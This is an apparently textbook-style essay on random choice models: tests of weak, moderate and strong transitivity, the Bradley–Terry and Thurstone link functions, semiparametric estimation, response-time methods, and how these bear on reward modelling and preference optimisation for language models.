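The statistic is the smaller number, 8.2. It exceeds the critical values at both the 5% level (4.23) and the 1% level (7.29), so we can reject intransitivity. The test is only approximate, since Toyoda derives the critical values for large samples and simulates the test with 100 or more choices per pair. With more alternatives, the statistic is the smallest value over all triples, and the critical values stay the same.

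The guarantee for an earlier test by Haddenhorst and colleagues holds only if no pair is evenly matched. In Toyoda's simulations with two evenly matched pairs, that test's false positive rate rose well above 5% as the number of choices grew. But it had more power than Toyoda's test when every true majority was only 55%.

### Rankings that change from one choice to the next

Someone can violate weak transitivity even if she has a transitive ranking in mind every time she chooses. Suppose her ranking, from best to worst, is equally often "a, b, c", "b, c, a" and "c, a, b". She then picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two thirds of the time.

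Michel Regenwetter and colleagues test a model that allows for this. In their mixture model, the person draws a strict ranking at random for each choice and follows it. Any ranking that puts a above b and b above c also puts a above c, which implies the triangle inequality

P(a,b) + P(b,c) − P(a,c) ≤ 1.

With up to five alternatives, the mixture model holds exactly when every such inequality does. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies this test to choices among five items, with 15 choices for each of the ten pairs. It reports that people with this damage often changed their minds but still had transitive preferences in this sense.

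The person with three equally likely rankings violates weak transitivity but just satisfies the inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone with P(a,b) = P(b,c) = 0.9 and P(a,c) = 0.6 satisfies weak transitivity but fails the inequality, because the total is 1.2. So neither condition implies the other. A difference representation requires moderate transitivity, which implies both conditions, so a violation of either one rules out such a representation.

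### Testing for utility differences

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give another example, besides Ryan's, of choices that satisfy strong transitivity but have no difference representation. A buyer compares four cars. Cars 1 to 4 travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and they rank in the same order for comfort. If two cars differ by at least 10 kilometres per litre, the buyer always picks the more economical one. Otherwise she chooses by comfort, with some noise.

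A person picks car 1 over car 2 with probability 0.75, and car 3 over car 4 with probability 0.625. Because the first probability is higher, the quadruple condition requires her to pick car 1 over car 3 at least as often as car 2 over car 4. But she violates the condition by picking car 1 over car 3 with probability 0.875, based on comfort, and car 2 over car 4 every time, based on fuel.

To detect this violation, an experimenter has to show that the probability of 0.75 is larger than the probability of 0.625, and that the probability of 0.875 is smaller than 1. With 50 choices per pair, the difference between 0.75 and 0.625 is only about 1.4 standard errors, so she would usually miss it. She would need about 110 choices per pair for the difference to be two standard errors.

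Monotonicity can be even harder to check directly. In Ryan's example, the two triples that violate it have long steps with probabilities of 0.720 and 0.756. An experimenter would need about 1,200 choices per pair to separate these by two standard errors. One short step has a probability of 0.550 and its counterpart 0.548, and she would need almost half a million choices per pair to confirm that difference by the same standard.

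Laurence Maloney and Joong Nam Yang's six-point test checks monotonicity without comparing individual pairs of probabilities. They devised it in 2003 for experiments in which an observer sees two pairs of stimuli and judges which pair differs more. The test is named for the six stimuli, in two triples, that monotonicity involves. The experimenter finds the scale that best fits the judgments, then simulates many sets of judgments from it. If the real judgments violate monotonicity worse than nearly all the simulated sets, sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The same approach works for choice frequencies, with choices simulated from the best-fitting utilities and link function.

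### Cycles in human choice

The best-known evidence against weak transitivity is an experiment that Tversky published in 1969. He used five lotteries whose chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. He displayed the chances as shaded sectors of a circle, so neighbouring lotteries looked almost equally likely to win, and some people chose the one with the larger prize. When these people compared lotteries from opposite ends of the range, the difference in chances was obvious and they chose the one with the better chance, so their preferences formed a cycle.

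Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight who showed signs of cyclic choices. Each of them then chose 20 times from every pair. The results contained apparent cycles, but with only 20 choices per pair, a majority must be at least 15 to 5 to be convincing on its own. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data with their test and found a significant violation of weak transitivity for only one of the eight.

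Tversky still has an example of intransitive choice, but his experiment doesn't show how common it is, because he selected participants for the behaviour he was looking for. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites analyses by Regenwetter and colleagues as evidence that violations are relatively scarce in both human and animal data. It still recommends reporting the proportion of intransitive triples whenever researchers derive a ranking from pairwise choices. I think a utility function that ranks alternatives by majority choice is a reasonable working assumption for most people, though experimenters can design options that make it fail for some.

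### Similar options are easier to compare

The problem with strong transitivity is more systematic. In 1969 Tversky and Russo asked people which of two shapes had the larger area. For the same difference in area, people found the comparison easier when the shapes resembled each other. Barbara Mellers and Karen Biagini reported a related effect for lotteries in 1994. When two lotteries had similar chances of winning, a difference in their prizes had more influence on the choice, and when the prizes were similar, a difference in the chances had more influence.

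Strong transitivity can fail for this reason. Suppose b and c are tall rectangles, with b slightly larger, and a is a square slightly larger than b. People can easily see that b is larger than c. Comparing the square with either rectangle is harder, so a may beat c less often than b does, even though a is larger than b. The shares 0.68, 0.82 and 0.70 have this pattern, which no simply scalable model can produce.

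He and Natenzon's moderate utility model keeps the utility function but adds a distance between alternatives:

P(a,b) = F((u(a) − u(b))/d(a,b)).

The distance d(a,b) is small when a and b are easy to compare. It must satisfy the triangle inequality, d(a,c) ≤ d(a,b) + d(b,c). When d is the same for every pair of different alternatives, the model reduces to the difference representation.

The model implies moderate transitivity. Suppose that u(a) ≥ u(b) ≥ u(c). Then

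(u(a) − u(c))/d(a,c) ≥ (u(a) − u(b) + u(b) − u(c))/(d(a,b) + d(b,c)).

The right-hand side is an average of the ratios for the two short steps, weighted by their distances, so it is at least as large as the smaller ratio. Since F is increasing, P(a,c) is at least the smaller of P(a,b) and P(b,c). P(a,c) can equal the smaller one only if all three probabilities are equal. He and Natenzon prove that moderate transitivity with this extra restriction on ties is also sufficient for the model.

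Our three shares fit a moderate utility model with a logistic link. For example, we can set u(a) = 8.30, u(b) = 1.52 and u(c) = 0, with distances of 9 between a and b, 1 between b and c, and 9.8 between a and c. Savage's example of the pony and the bicycles also fits. In the model, the bicycles are close together and the pony is far from all of them, so the boy can be almost certain which of two bicycles he prefers and still hesitate between either of them and the pony.

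However, equal probabilities no longer imply equal utility gaps. In the example, a is chosen over b less often than b is chosen over c, but the utility gap between a and b is more than four times as large. Other distances would fit the same shares with an even larger gap. We can no longer use equal probabilities to mark off equal steps in utility unless we know the distances.

One solution is to calculate the distances from the options' attributes. Cassidy Shubatt and Jeffrey Yang do this in their 2024 model of comparison complexity, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences on each attribute, measured in units of utility. Suppose one option is better by 3 on one attribute and worse by 2 on another. The utility gap is 1 and the distance is 5, so the ratio of gap to distance is 0.2. An option that is better by 0.5 on both attributes has the same utility gap, but the distance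 is 1, so the ratio is 1. The model therefore predicts few mistakes when one option is better on every attribute, which avoids the excess of dominance violations that difference-based noise predicts.

*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the randomness of people's choices can be a misleading measure of how difficult a comparison is. In its framework, the chooser is unsure how good two options are, receives some information, and picks the option with the higher expected utility. If the information is worthless and one option looked better from the start, she picks that option every time, even though she has learned nothing about the options. With useful but imperfect information, she would sometimes choose the other option and would do better on average. The paper proves that randomness, confidence and the expected value of the choice are unrelated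 in general, although they move together under restrictions that cover some familiar models, such as the logit.

### Testing a whole model at once

Shah and colleagues prove that, for any set of four or more options, some strongly transitive choice probabilities are far from every difference representation. The average squared error stays above a fixed positive constant whatever utilities and link we choose, even if we allow links with flat stretches. Strong transitivity therefore doesn't guarantee that a difference representation will be a good approximation. Shah and colleagues also quote Ballinger and Wilcox, who in 1997 rejected all the specific links they tried but found that strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny."

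Dropping the assumption of a known link function need not make the probabilities much harder to estimate. With one comparison per pair, Shah and colleagues show that the best achievable average squared error under strong transitivity shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of alternatives. This is nearly the same rate as with a known link, though their method requires an impractical amount of computation. Under only moderate or weak transitivity, no method can do much better in the worst case than one that assumes nothing. With a moderate utility model, we therefore lose statistical precision as well as a common scale for utility differences, unless we have additional information about the distances.

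Given a particular link function, an analyst can test whether any utilities fit the data. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) does this for the Bradley–Terry model by measuring how far the choice probabilities are from the nearest model of that kind. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the approach to other link functions.

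They estimate the utilities from half the data, then use the other half to check the predictions. Suppose the model predicts a probability F for some pair, and the first alternative wins Z out of k comparisons in the second half. The obvious measure of error, (Z/k − F)², is positive on average even if the prediction is exactly right, because of sampling error. Makur and Singh instead use

Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) − 2F·Z/k + F².

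If the true probability is p, this expression averages exactly (p − F)², so its average is zero when the prediction is correct. They sum it over all pairs and compare the total with results from data they simulate from models with the chosen link.

Makur and Singh applied the test to a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two chatbots. They ranked the chatbots by how often each appeared in the data, and repeated the test for different random splits of the data into halves. With small groups of chatbots, only about 10% of splits exceeded the threshold for either the logistic or the normal link. With 21 chatbots, about 60% did. They interpret this as a 40% chance that the data are within normal statistical deviations from the Bradley–Terry model. I don't think this interpretation is valid, because the splits all reuse the same data and are not independent experiments. The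 result suggests that one number per chatbot fits a large group worse than a small one.

The order of the answers may explain part of the misfit. Makur and Singh separated comparisons in which a chatbot's answer came first from those in which it came second, but the model predicts the same probability for both. A preference for the first answer would violate balance and increase the test statistic, even if each chatbot had a well-defined utility. Home advantage would have the same effect in their basketball data, which separate home and away games. The models fitted the basketball results from a short run of seasons but not from a long one, as we would expect if the strength of a team changes.

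In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) studied the Elo system, which predicts results with the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts both players' ratings after each game. They randomly swapped the two sides in each comparison to remove order effects, and rejected the Bradley–Terry model for all eight of their datasets: chess, Go, renju, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, the card game Hearthstone and chatbot comparisons.

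Some of these rejections are more informative than others. For six of the datasets, the main test estimates ratings from half the games, then checks whether adding them to a Bradley–Terry model improves its fit to the other half. But the model can already represent any difference between two players' ratings by adjusting their strengths. Only the sum of the ratings is new, and after random swapping, the sum cannot help to predict which side wins. As described, the test should have almost no power to detect a violation, and I would not put much weight on its results. A further test uses each player's rating at the time of the game, and with a fast enough updating rate it also rejects the model in all eight datasets. But this test can detect changes in skill over time, so its rejections may show only that players' utilities change.

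The main test did not reject the model for chatbots or Hearthstone, so Tang and colleagues tried one that can detect cycles because it gives each player two numbers instead of one. This test rejected the model in both cases. But the extra terms can also fit a link that is not logistic, so the result doesn't rule out every difference representation.

A statistically clear violation may also be too small to matter. The chatbot dataset has about 1.5 million comparisons, enough to detect tiny departures from the model. Tang and colleagues compared how well different methods predict the next result, using a loss where lower is better and always predicting 50% scores 0.693.

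| Dataset | Elo | Several numbers per player | Separate estimate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Tennis | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Hearthstone | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

For chatbots, giving up the single rating does not improve predictions. In tennis, where players average only about 50 games each, the more flexible methods do worse because they have too much to estimate. They do better in Hearthstone, which has only 27 types of deck and thousands of games for each. So Elo can predict well even when the axioms are violated, provided the violations are small or the data are too sparse for a more flexible method to exploit them.

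Good predictions for the pairs that people usually compare do not guarantee a correct ranking of the rest. Tang and colleagues construct an example with five players whose true probabilities satisfy strong transitivity. Player 2 beats player 3 60% of the time, but the two never meet. The only games are these:

| Game | Winning probability of the first player | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0.99 | 4.60 |
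| 2 against 4 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 4 against 5 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 3 against 5 | 0.99 | 4.60 |

The Bradley–Terry model fits all four pairings perfectly. With player 5 rated 0, player 3 gets 4.60 and player 2 gets 0.89, so the model predicts that player 3 will nearly always beat player 2. This prediction is wrong because the model adds the rating gaps between players 2 and 4 and between players 4 and 5, which implies that player 2 beats player 5 71% of the time, when the true figure is 99%. More games between the same pairs would not reveal the mistake, because four pairings that connect five players without forming a loop cannot test the model. One additional pairing, such as player 2 against player 5, would reveal it.

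## Choosing the link function

A test may reject the Bradley–Terry model because the logistic link is wrong, even if a utility function does underlie the choices. Debreu's axioms do not determine the link, because every strictly increasing, symmetric link F yields choice probabilities that satisfy balance and the quadruple condition. The theorem guarantees only that some F fits, and the data determine F only at the utility differences that occur. If the best and worst alternatives are three units apart, the data do not determine F beyond 3.

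An experimenter can measure the link function F along a standard sequence when the options are jars of coins, but not when they are twenty wines, because the wines have no known utility gaps to plot the choice probabilities against. Most researchers therefore pick a link in advance, usually the logistic one.

### What singles out the logistic link

The best-known argument for the logistic link starts from a condition on menus of any size, which Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Let p(a,A) be the probability of choosing a from the menu A. As Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021) state it in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, Luce's choice axiom is

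p(a,A) = p(a,B) · p(B,A)

for every smaller menu B that contains a, where p(B,A) is the probability that the choice from A falls somewhere in B. For example, the probability of ordering the Rioja from a wine list must equal the probability of ordering some red, times the probability of picking the Rioja from a list of the reds alone.

If B contains only a and b, the axiom gives p(a,A) = P(a,b) · p(B,A) and p(b,A) = P(b,a) · p(B,A). Dividing one by the other shows that the odds of a against b are the same on every menu. On the menu {a,b,c}, the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c equal the odds of a against c, because p(b,A) cancels. Written with pairwise probabilities, this is the product rule:

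P(a,b)P(b,c)P(c,a) = P(b,a)P(c,b)P(a,c).

If no probability is zero, the product rule alone yields the logistic link. Pick any alternative c as a reference point and let u(a) = ln(P(a,c)/P(c,a)), with u(c) = 0. Rearranging the product rule gives

P(a,b)/P(b,a) = [P(a,c)/P(c,a)] · [P(c,b)/P(b,c)] = e^(u(a) − u(b)).

Since P(a,b) and P(b,a) add up to 1, P(a,b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)).

This derivation works for finite sets and needs neither solvability nor an Archimedean axiom. Scott and Suppes showed that when the link is unknown, checking groups of alternatives up to any fixed size is not enough to test the model. For the logistic link, checking groups of three is enough when the data cover every pair, a result that Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor (2024), in *Cycle conditions for “Luce rationality”*, trace to Luce and Suppes. The derivation uses only triples that contain c, so with ten alternatives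 it is enough to check 36 of the 120 triples. When some pairs are missing, Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues show that every cycle of observed pairs must be as probable as its reverse. For example, if people have compared four wines only in a ring (w with x, x with y, y with z, z with w), no triple is complete, so only the full four-step cycle can contradict the model.

Pairwise choices can obey the product rule even when the choice axiom fails. Suppose someone is indifferent between a Rioja and a Riesling, and the restaurant adds a second, identical Rioja to the list. Under the choice axiom, her probability of ordering the Riesling drops from 1/2 to 1/3, though she would presumably still order it about half the time. The pairwise probabilities are all 1/2, so they satisfy the product rule. The product rule is also easier to test, because the choice axiom requires data for all possible menus,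 as *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen arguments that lead to the logistic link. One, from Bühlmann and Huber in 1963, assumes that the players' win totals contain all the information that the results give about their strengths. Suppose a beat b, b beat c and c beat a. Reversing all three results leaves every player's total the same, so the relative likelihood of the two sets of results cannot depend on the strengths. The two sets are equally likely when the players are equally strong, so they must always be equally likely, which is the product rule. This is a good reason for statisticians to like the model, but it doesn't show that players' actual results will follow it.

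Jech gave another argument in 1983, for teams a and c that have never met but have both played b. He counts a as better than c if a beats b and b beats c, counts c as better if both results go the other way, and ignores mixed results. The odds that a is better than c are then the odds that a beats b multiplied by the odds that b beats c, as the product rule requires. Jech called this the "one and only one correct way" to compare such teams, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold." The argument assumes that odds calculated through a third team match the odds in a direct game, which is the point at issue.

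In Thurstone's model, each alternative has its own random error. If these errors are independent and have a double exponential distribution, their difference is logistic, which also gives the logistic link. But Yellott (1977) proved in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that other error distributions produce exactly the same pairwise probabilities, so even a perfect logistic fit does not determine the distribution of the errors.

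We also have reason to expect the product rule to fail in data that pool hurried and unhurried choices. In Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' model, the chooser's utilities stay fixed while the noise shrinks as she gets more time to decide. Suppose utilities are one unit apart, half the choices are unhurried, with P = σ(2z) for a utility gap of z, and half are hurried, with P = σ(0.4z). Each half obeys the product rule, but the pooled probabilities are 0.740 for a gap of one unit and 0.836 for a gap of two, where the product rule would require 0.890. The pooled choices still have a difference representation, because the average of two increasing links is an increasing link, but that link is not logistic.

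### How far apart the links are

Suppose P(a,b) = P(b,c) = 0.7. Under a logistic link, the odds are 7 to 3 for each step and 49 to 9 for both combined, so P(a,c) = 49/58, or about 0.845. Under a normal link, each step is 0.524 standard deviations, so P(a,c) = Φ(1.049), or about 0.853. Under a linear link, each step adds 0.2 to a baseline of 0.5, so P(a,c) = 0.9.

An experimenter could distinguish the linear link from the logistic one with about 300 choices between a and c. To distinguish the normal link from the logistic one, with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, she would need

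n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ = 0.845 and p₁ = 0.853. Without rounding the probabilities, this is about 15,700 choices, and it assumes that she already knows the other two probabilities exactly. If she has to estimate them as well, she needs about 35,000 choices for each of the three pairs.

Longer chains make the test easier:

| Steps of 0.7 | Logistic link | Normal link | Choices needed to tell them apart |
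|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.853 | 15,700 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.942 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.996 | 850 |

A linear link reaches certainty before the third step. Rare lapses of attention matter most when choice probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If a chooser with a normal link picks at random on 1% of occasions, her probability of choosing the preferred option over five steps falls from 0.996 to 0.991, halfway to the logistic prediction.

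In *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (1990), Hal Stern built a family of models that connects the logistic and normal links. Each of two players scores points at random at a constant rate, and the first to reach r points wins. When r = 1, the winning probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model, and as r grows they approach Thurstone's. With r = 3, if A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then A beats C with probability 0.850, which is more than halfway from the logistic value to the normal one.

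Stern returned to the question in *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992), where "linear" means that the model depends on a difference in strengths, not that the link is a straight line. Hamilton and colleagues cite that paper, along with work by Chambers and Cox from 1967, for the finding that logistic and normal models are usually very similar once fitted to data. The calculations above show why. The similarity does not extend to every link; the linear one, for example, differs. Similar fits are also little evidence that two models agree on pairs far outside the range of the data.

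### What a wrong link does

Suppose the true link is F and an analyst fits G. To predict every probability perfectly, she would have to give a and b scores that differ by

G⁻¹(F(u(a) − u(b))).

For these differences, the one between a and c must also equal the sum of those from a to b and from b to c. If we write m(z) for G⁻¹(F(z)), this means m(x + y) = m(x) + m(y), which is Cauchy's functional equation. When the utility gaps fill an interval, every increasing solution has the form m(z) = kz, so G must be the same link as F in different units.

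For example, a chooser with a linear link might have P(a,b) = P(b,c) = 0.7 and P(a,c) = 0.9. The logistic link turns 0.7 into a utility gap of 0.85 and 0.9 into a gap of 2.20, but two gaps of 0.85 add up to only about 1.7. With equal numbers of choices for each pair, the best logistic fit predicts 0.725 for P(a,b) and P(b,c), and 0.875 for P(a,c).

The ranking is correct in this example, and it always will be with enough data if every pair of alternatives is compared equally often. Under any difference representation, a better alternative is more likely to be chosen over any third alternative, so it has more wins in total. A logistic fit matches each alternative's predicted number of wins to its observed number, so it gives the better alternative the higher score.

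With an incomplete set of pairs, however, a wrong link can reverse the ranking. Suppose the same chooser also picks d over c with probability 0.88, and the analyst has data only for a against b, b against c, and d against c. On the true scale, a is 0.40 above c and d is 0.38 above it. The logistic fit puts a 1.69 above c and d 1.99 above it, so it ranks d first. It also matches all three observed probabilities exactly, so the analyst can't detect the error from the fit. Tang and colleagues' five-player example showed the same danger, but here it arises even though the chooser has a valid utility function.

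Utility differences are more sensitive than rankings to the choice of link, and they can be wrong even when the ranking is right. Suppose the true link is again linear, and the analyst observes only P(a,b) = 0.85 and P(b,c) = 0.60. If c has utility 0 and a has utility 1, the true utility of b is 0.22, but a logistic fit gives 0.19. An adviser who maximizes expected utility using the fitted values would recommend a 20% chance of a, with c otherwise, over b for certain, although the true utilities favor b.

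### Estimating utilities without a known link

Since the 1970s, econometricians have developed methods that do not require choosing a link. They usually describe alternatives by attributes, such as the price and duration of a journey, and estimate the weight of each attribute in the utility function. Every choice then provides information about the same few weights, even if each pair of journeys appears only once. In a single-index model, the attributes affect the choice probability only through the utility gap, which an unknown increasing link converts into a probability.

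*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) reviews the main estimators. Cosslett's 1983 method finds the best increasing link for each candidate utility function, then keeps the candidate that makes the observed choices most likely. To find the link, the analyst sorts the pairs by predicted utility gap and averages neighbouring shares wherever the observed share falls as the gap grows. If gaps of 1, 2 and 3 have shares of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 from equal numbers of choices, the best increasing link gives 0.6, 0.75 and 0.75. Klein and Spady's 1993 estimator instead fits a smooth curve for the link. In large samples, it is as precise as any estimator can be without knowing the link.

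Aaron Han's 1987 rank-based estimator does not estimate the link. Given one comparison that the first alternative won and another that it lost, a good utility function should usually predict a larger gap in the one it won. The estimator picks the utility function that does this most often. Robert Sherman proved in 1993 that the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of choices, but Han's estimator is generally less precise than Klein and Spady's.

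All three methods assume that the same link applies to every pair. Charles Manski's 1975 maximum score estimator requires only that the better alternative is chosen more than half the time, so it allows for pairs that are unusually easy or hard to compare, as in He and Natenzon's moderate utility model. It picks the utility function that correctly predicts the most choices. It converges more slowly, at rate n^(−1/3), and for flexible utility functions it generally recovers only the sign of each utility gap.

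If all pairs share the same link, we can also recover the sizes of the utility gaps, because gaps must add up along chains, which is also why a wrong link fails. If two utility functions fit the same data with different links, the gaps of one are an increasing function m of the gaps of the other. Since both sets of gaps add up this way, m satisfies Cauchy's equation and, being increasing, is linear. The two utility functions therefore differ only in zero and unit. The argument requires enough triples of alternatives to cover the range of gaps. This requirement serves as the solvability condition.

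### Preference learning with an unknown link

Kallus applies these ideas to training a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. The probability of preferring response y₁ to y₀ for a prompt x is Φ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀)), where both the reward r and the link Φ are unknown. The goal is to find the model with the highest average reward among those that stay within a fixed distance of a reference model, usually the model before this training. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the best model has the form

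π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β),

where π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x and the distance limit determines β. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x.

The last term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, and the unknown link absorbs β. So if the best model is among those considered, its log-probability ratios serve as utilities in a single-index model. The unit of utility doesn't matter, because the developer can rescale the trained model to meet the distance limit.

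Kallus adapts three of the econometric estimators to this setting:

| Method | Treatment of the link | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| PSPO, after Cosslett | Fits the best increasing link for each candidate model | Approaches the best model, at an unknown rate |
| OSPO, after Klein and Spady | Estimates the link by smoothing | Error of about √(log n/n) for simple sets of models; errors in the link have only a second-order effect |
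| RSPO, after Han | Does not estimate the link | The same rate for simple sets of models, but it can be much slower for complex ones |

OSPO cannot distinguish a reward function from its negative, so it needs a check that higher rewards go with more wins. The guarantees also hold only if training finds the exact optimum, which nobody can ensure for a neural network. For RSPO, Kallus has to replace the rank-based objective with a smooth one based on the logistic function, which makes the method somewhat sensitive to the link function again.

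Kallus found this sensitivity in simulations with 1,000 comparisons each, repeated 1,000 times. The simulated chooser's link was logistic in some simulations and increasingly flat around zero in others, where small differences in reward hardly affected the choice. All the methods did well with a logistic link. As the link flattened, RSPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method that assumes a logistic link, did worse. PSPO's results stayed roughly constant but were less good overall, and OSPO did best throughout.

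Kallus also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on simulated choices for 5,000 prompts, using another model's scores as the true rewards. DPO again got worse as the link moved away from the logistic, but this time RSPO was the most stable of the new methods. Because there were only four repetitions, Kallus advises reading these results qualitatively. They show that a badly wrong link can do harm, but they don't measure how far people's link is from logistic. Like the single-index model, the new methods also assume that one link fits every prompt and every pair. This assumption fails if similar responses are easier to compare.

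Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid estimating reward differences and use only their sign. They study reinforcement learning, in which a policy chooses a sequence of actions, and they assume a smooth, symmetric, strictly increasing link with a positive slope at zero. Each update has four steps:

1. Change the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. Run the old and new policies, and collect N pairs of batches, each with D runs.
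3. Ask an evaluator which batch in each pair has the higher average reward.
4. Move the parameters in the random direction if the new policy wins the majority vote, and in the opposite direction if it loses.

Taking a majority vote between batches of outcomes doesn't require choosing a link function, because every symmetric link gives the better batch more than half the votes on average. The batches matter because a policy's outcomes are a lottery. The earlier lottery with a 30% chance of its better prize had a higher expected utility than the sure thing but won only 48% of comparisons between single outcomes, so a majority vote would tend to pick the sure thing. With batches of ten, the lottery wins about 61%. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to average the rewards of a large batch accurately.

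They prove that the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the average reward, though not necessarily the best policy. Apart from constants and logarithms, the remaining slope is at most

√d · (√(H/T) + 1/(√F′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε),

where d is the number of parameters, H the length of a run, T the number of updates and F′(0) the slope of the link at zero. The last term, ε, is the smallest difference between policies that the batches can reliably reveal, and it is at most of order H/√D. Halving the voting error takes 16 times as many votes.

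Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, against a similar algorithm, ZPG, that assumes a logistic link:

| Robot and true link | ZPG | Sign-SZPO |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, logistic | 1,734 | 1,589 |
| HalfCheetah, linear | 1,346 | 1,542 |
| Hopper, logistic | 3,079 | 3,055 |
| Hopper, linear | 2,831 | 3,006 |

Of the two algorithms, ZPG has the higher average reward when its link is correct and the lower when its link is wrong. Zhang and Ying explain that with the wrong link, ZPG still gets the direction of each update right but misjudges its size. The experiment is a weak test of this explanation because both algorithms saw only one comparison per update. Each estimated probability is therefore 0 or 1, which gives no information about the size of a reward difference under any link.

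### Response times

All the methods so far assume something about the noise, at least that it is equally likely to favour either alternative. Without that assumption, the alternative chosen more often may not have the higher utility. Suppose someone feels that the Rioja is better by 1 on 70% of occasions, and that the Riesling is better by 4 on the other 30%. She usually orders the Rioja, but on average she values the Riesling 0.5 more.

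Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, show that response times can help to detect such cases. Psychologists have long found that people decide faster when the difference between two options is larger. If this holds for the difference that the person feels at the moment of choice, she will order the Riesling quickly and the Rioja slowly. Let p be the probability of choosing x over y, and let Tₓ(t) and Tᵧ(t) be the shares of x choices and y choices that take no longer than t. If

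(1 − p)Tᵧ(t) ≤ pTₓ(t) for every t,

then the utility of x is at least as high as the utility of y, whatever the distribution of the noise. In other words, if we impose any time limit and count only the choices made within it, x never falls behind. Since fast choices reflect large differences, this means that differences above any given size favour x at least as often as y, so the average difference cannot favour y. In the wine example, the Riesling leads the early count, so the test rightly refuses to conclude that she prefers the Rioja.

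If the noise is symmetric, response times can also show which of two alternatives, x and y, has the higher utility, even if the person has never chosen between them. Suppose the person chooses z over x with probability p, and the average utility gap is g. By symmetry, gaps above 2g are as common as gaps below zero, so they occur with probability 1 − p. Larger gaps produce faster choices, so these gaps account for the fastest (1 − p)/p of all z choices. The response time at that percentile therefore corresponds to a gap of exactly 2g. If p = 0.75, for example, a third of the z choices are faster than this time. If the corresponding time for z against y is shorter, the gap between z and y is larger, so x has a higher utility than y.

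With a difference representation, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can use response times to predict the probability of choosing x over y without knowing the link. Suppose z is chosen over x with probability 0.625 and over y with probability 0.8. The noisy utility gap between z and x exceeds its average in half of all choices between them. These are the fastest 80% of the choices of z over x, since larger gaps produce faster choices and 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Suppose these are the ones made in under 1.2 seconds, and that 88% of the choices of z over y are also that fast. The gap between z and y then exceeds the average gap between z and x with probability 0.8 × 0.88, or about 0.70. Because the noise is the same for every pair, this is also the probability of choosing x over y.

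These predictions assume that a given utility gap takes equally long to judge in every pair, instead of making an assumption about the link. That is plausible for jars of coins but doubtful for options that take different amounts of time to read. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the time-limit test still works when response times contain independent noise, as long as the noise does not systematically make easy choices slower than hard ones.

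## When learned preference models have such a representation

Developers who train language models on people's choices rarely offer the same pair of responses twice, so they cannot estimate choice probabilities from frequencies. They typically collect one choice per pair and use the choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives response y to prompt x a score r(x,y). Training makes the observed choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose y₁ over y₂ with probability

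σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)).

These predictions have a difference representation whatever the data, because the formula that generates them is itself a difference representation. If the raters had flipped coins, or had preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, the network's predictions would still satisfy balance, the quadruple condition and monotonicity. Checking the axioms on a reward model's output therefore provides no information about people. Debreu's question concerns the raters' own choice probabilities, which the reward model only approximates. The scores used in later training are a further step removed from those probabilities, since a developer may rescale them or combine them with other scores.

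Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give conditions that would make the approximation exact. Every response has a fixed utility. Each rater adds a personal bias to each response and picks the one with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. Under these conditions, each rater always makes the same choice from a given pair, and all the randomness comes from which rater answers. The same formula also describes a single person with noisy judgment, so even a perfect fit would not show whether raters are unsure or disagree with each other.

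### What the choices determine

If raters only compare responses to the same prompt, adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves all the model's predictions unchanged. The choices therefore determine reward differences between responses to the same prompt, but not between responses to different prompts. A poem that scores 3 isn't necessarily a better response than an answer to a tax question that scores 1.

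The missing levels don't matter when a developer picks the best of several responses to one prompt. They also cancel when she compares two language models by their average reward on the same prompts. But they do matter if she keeps only the training examples that score above a threshold, because the threshold means something different for each prompt.

Because the link is logistic, a gap of 1 means raters split 73 to 27 on any prompt. Gaps are therefore comparable as measures of agreement, but a gap of 1 between two film recommendations may matter far less than the same gap between two answers about drug doses.

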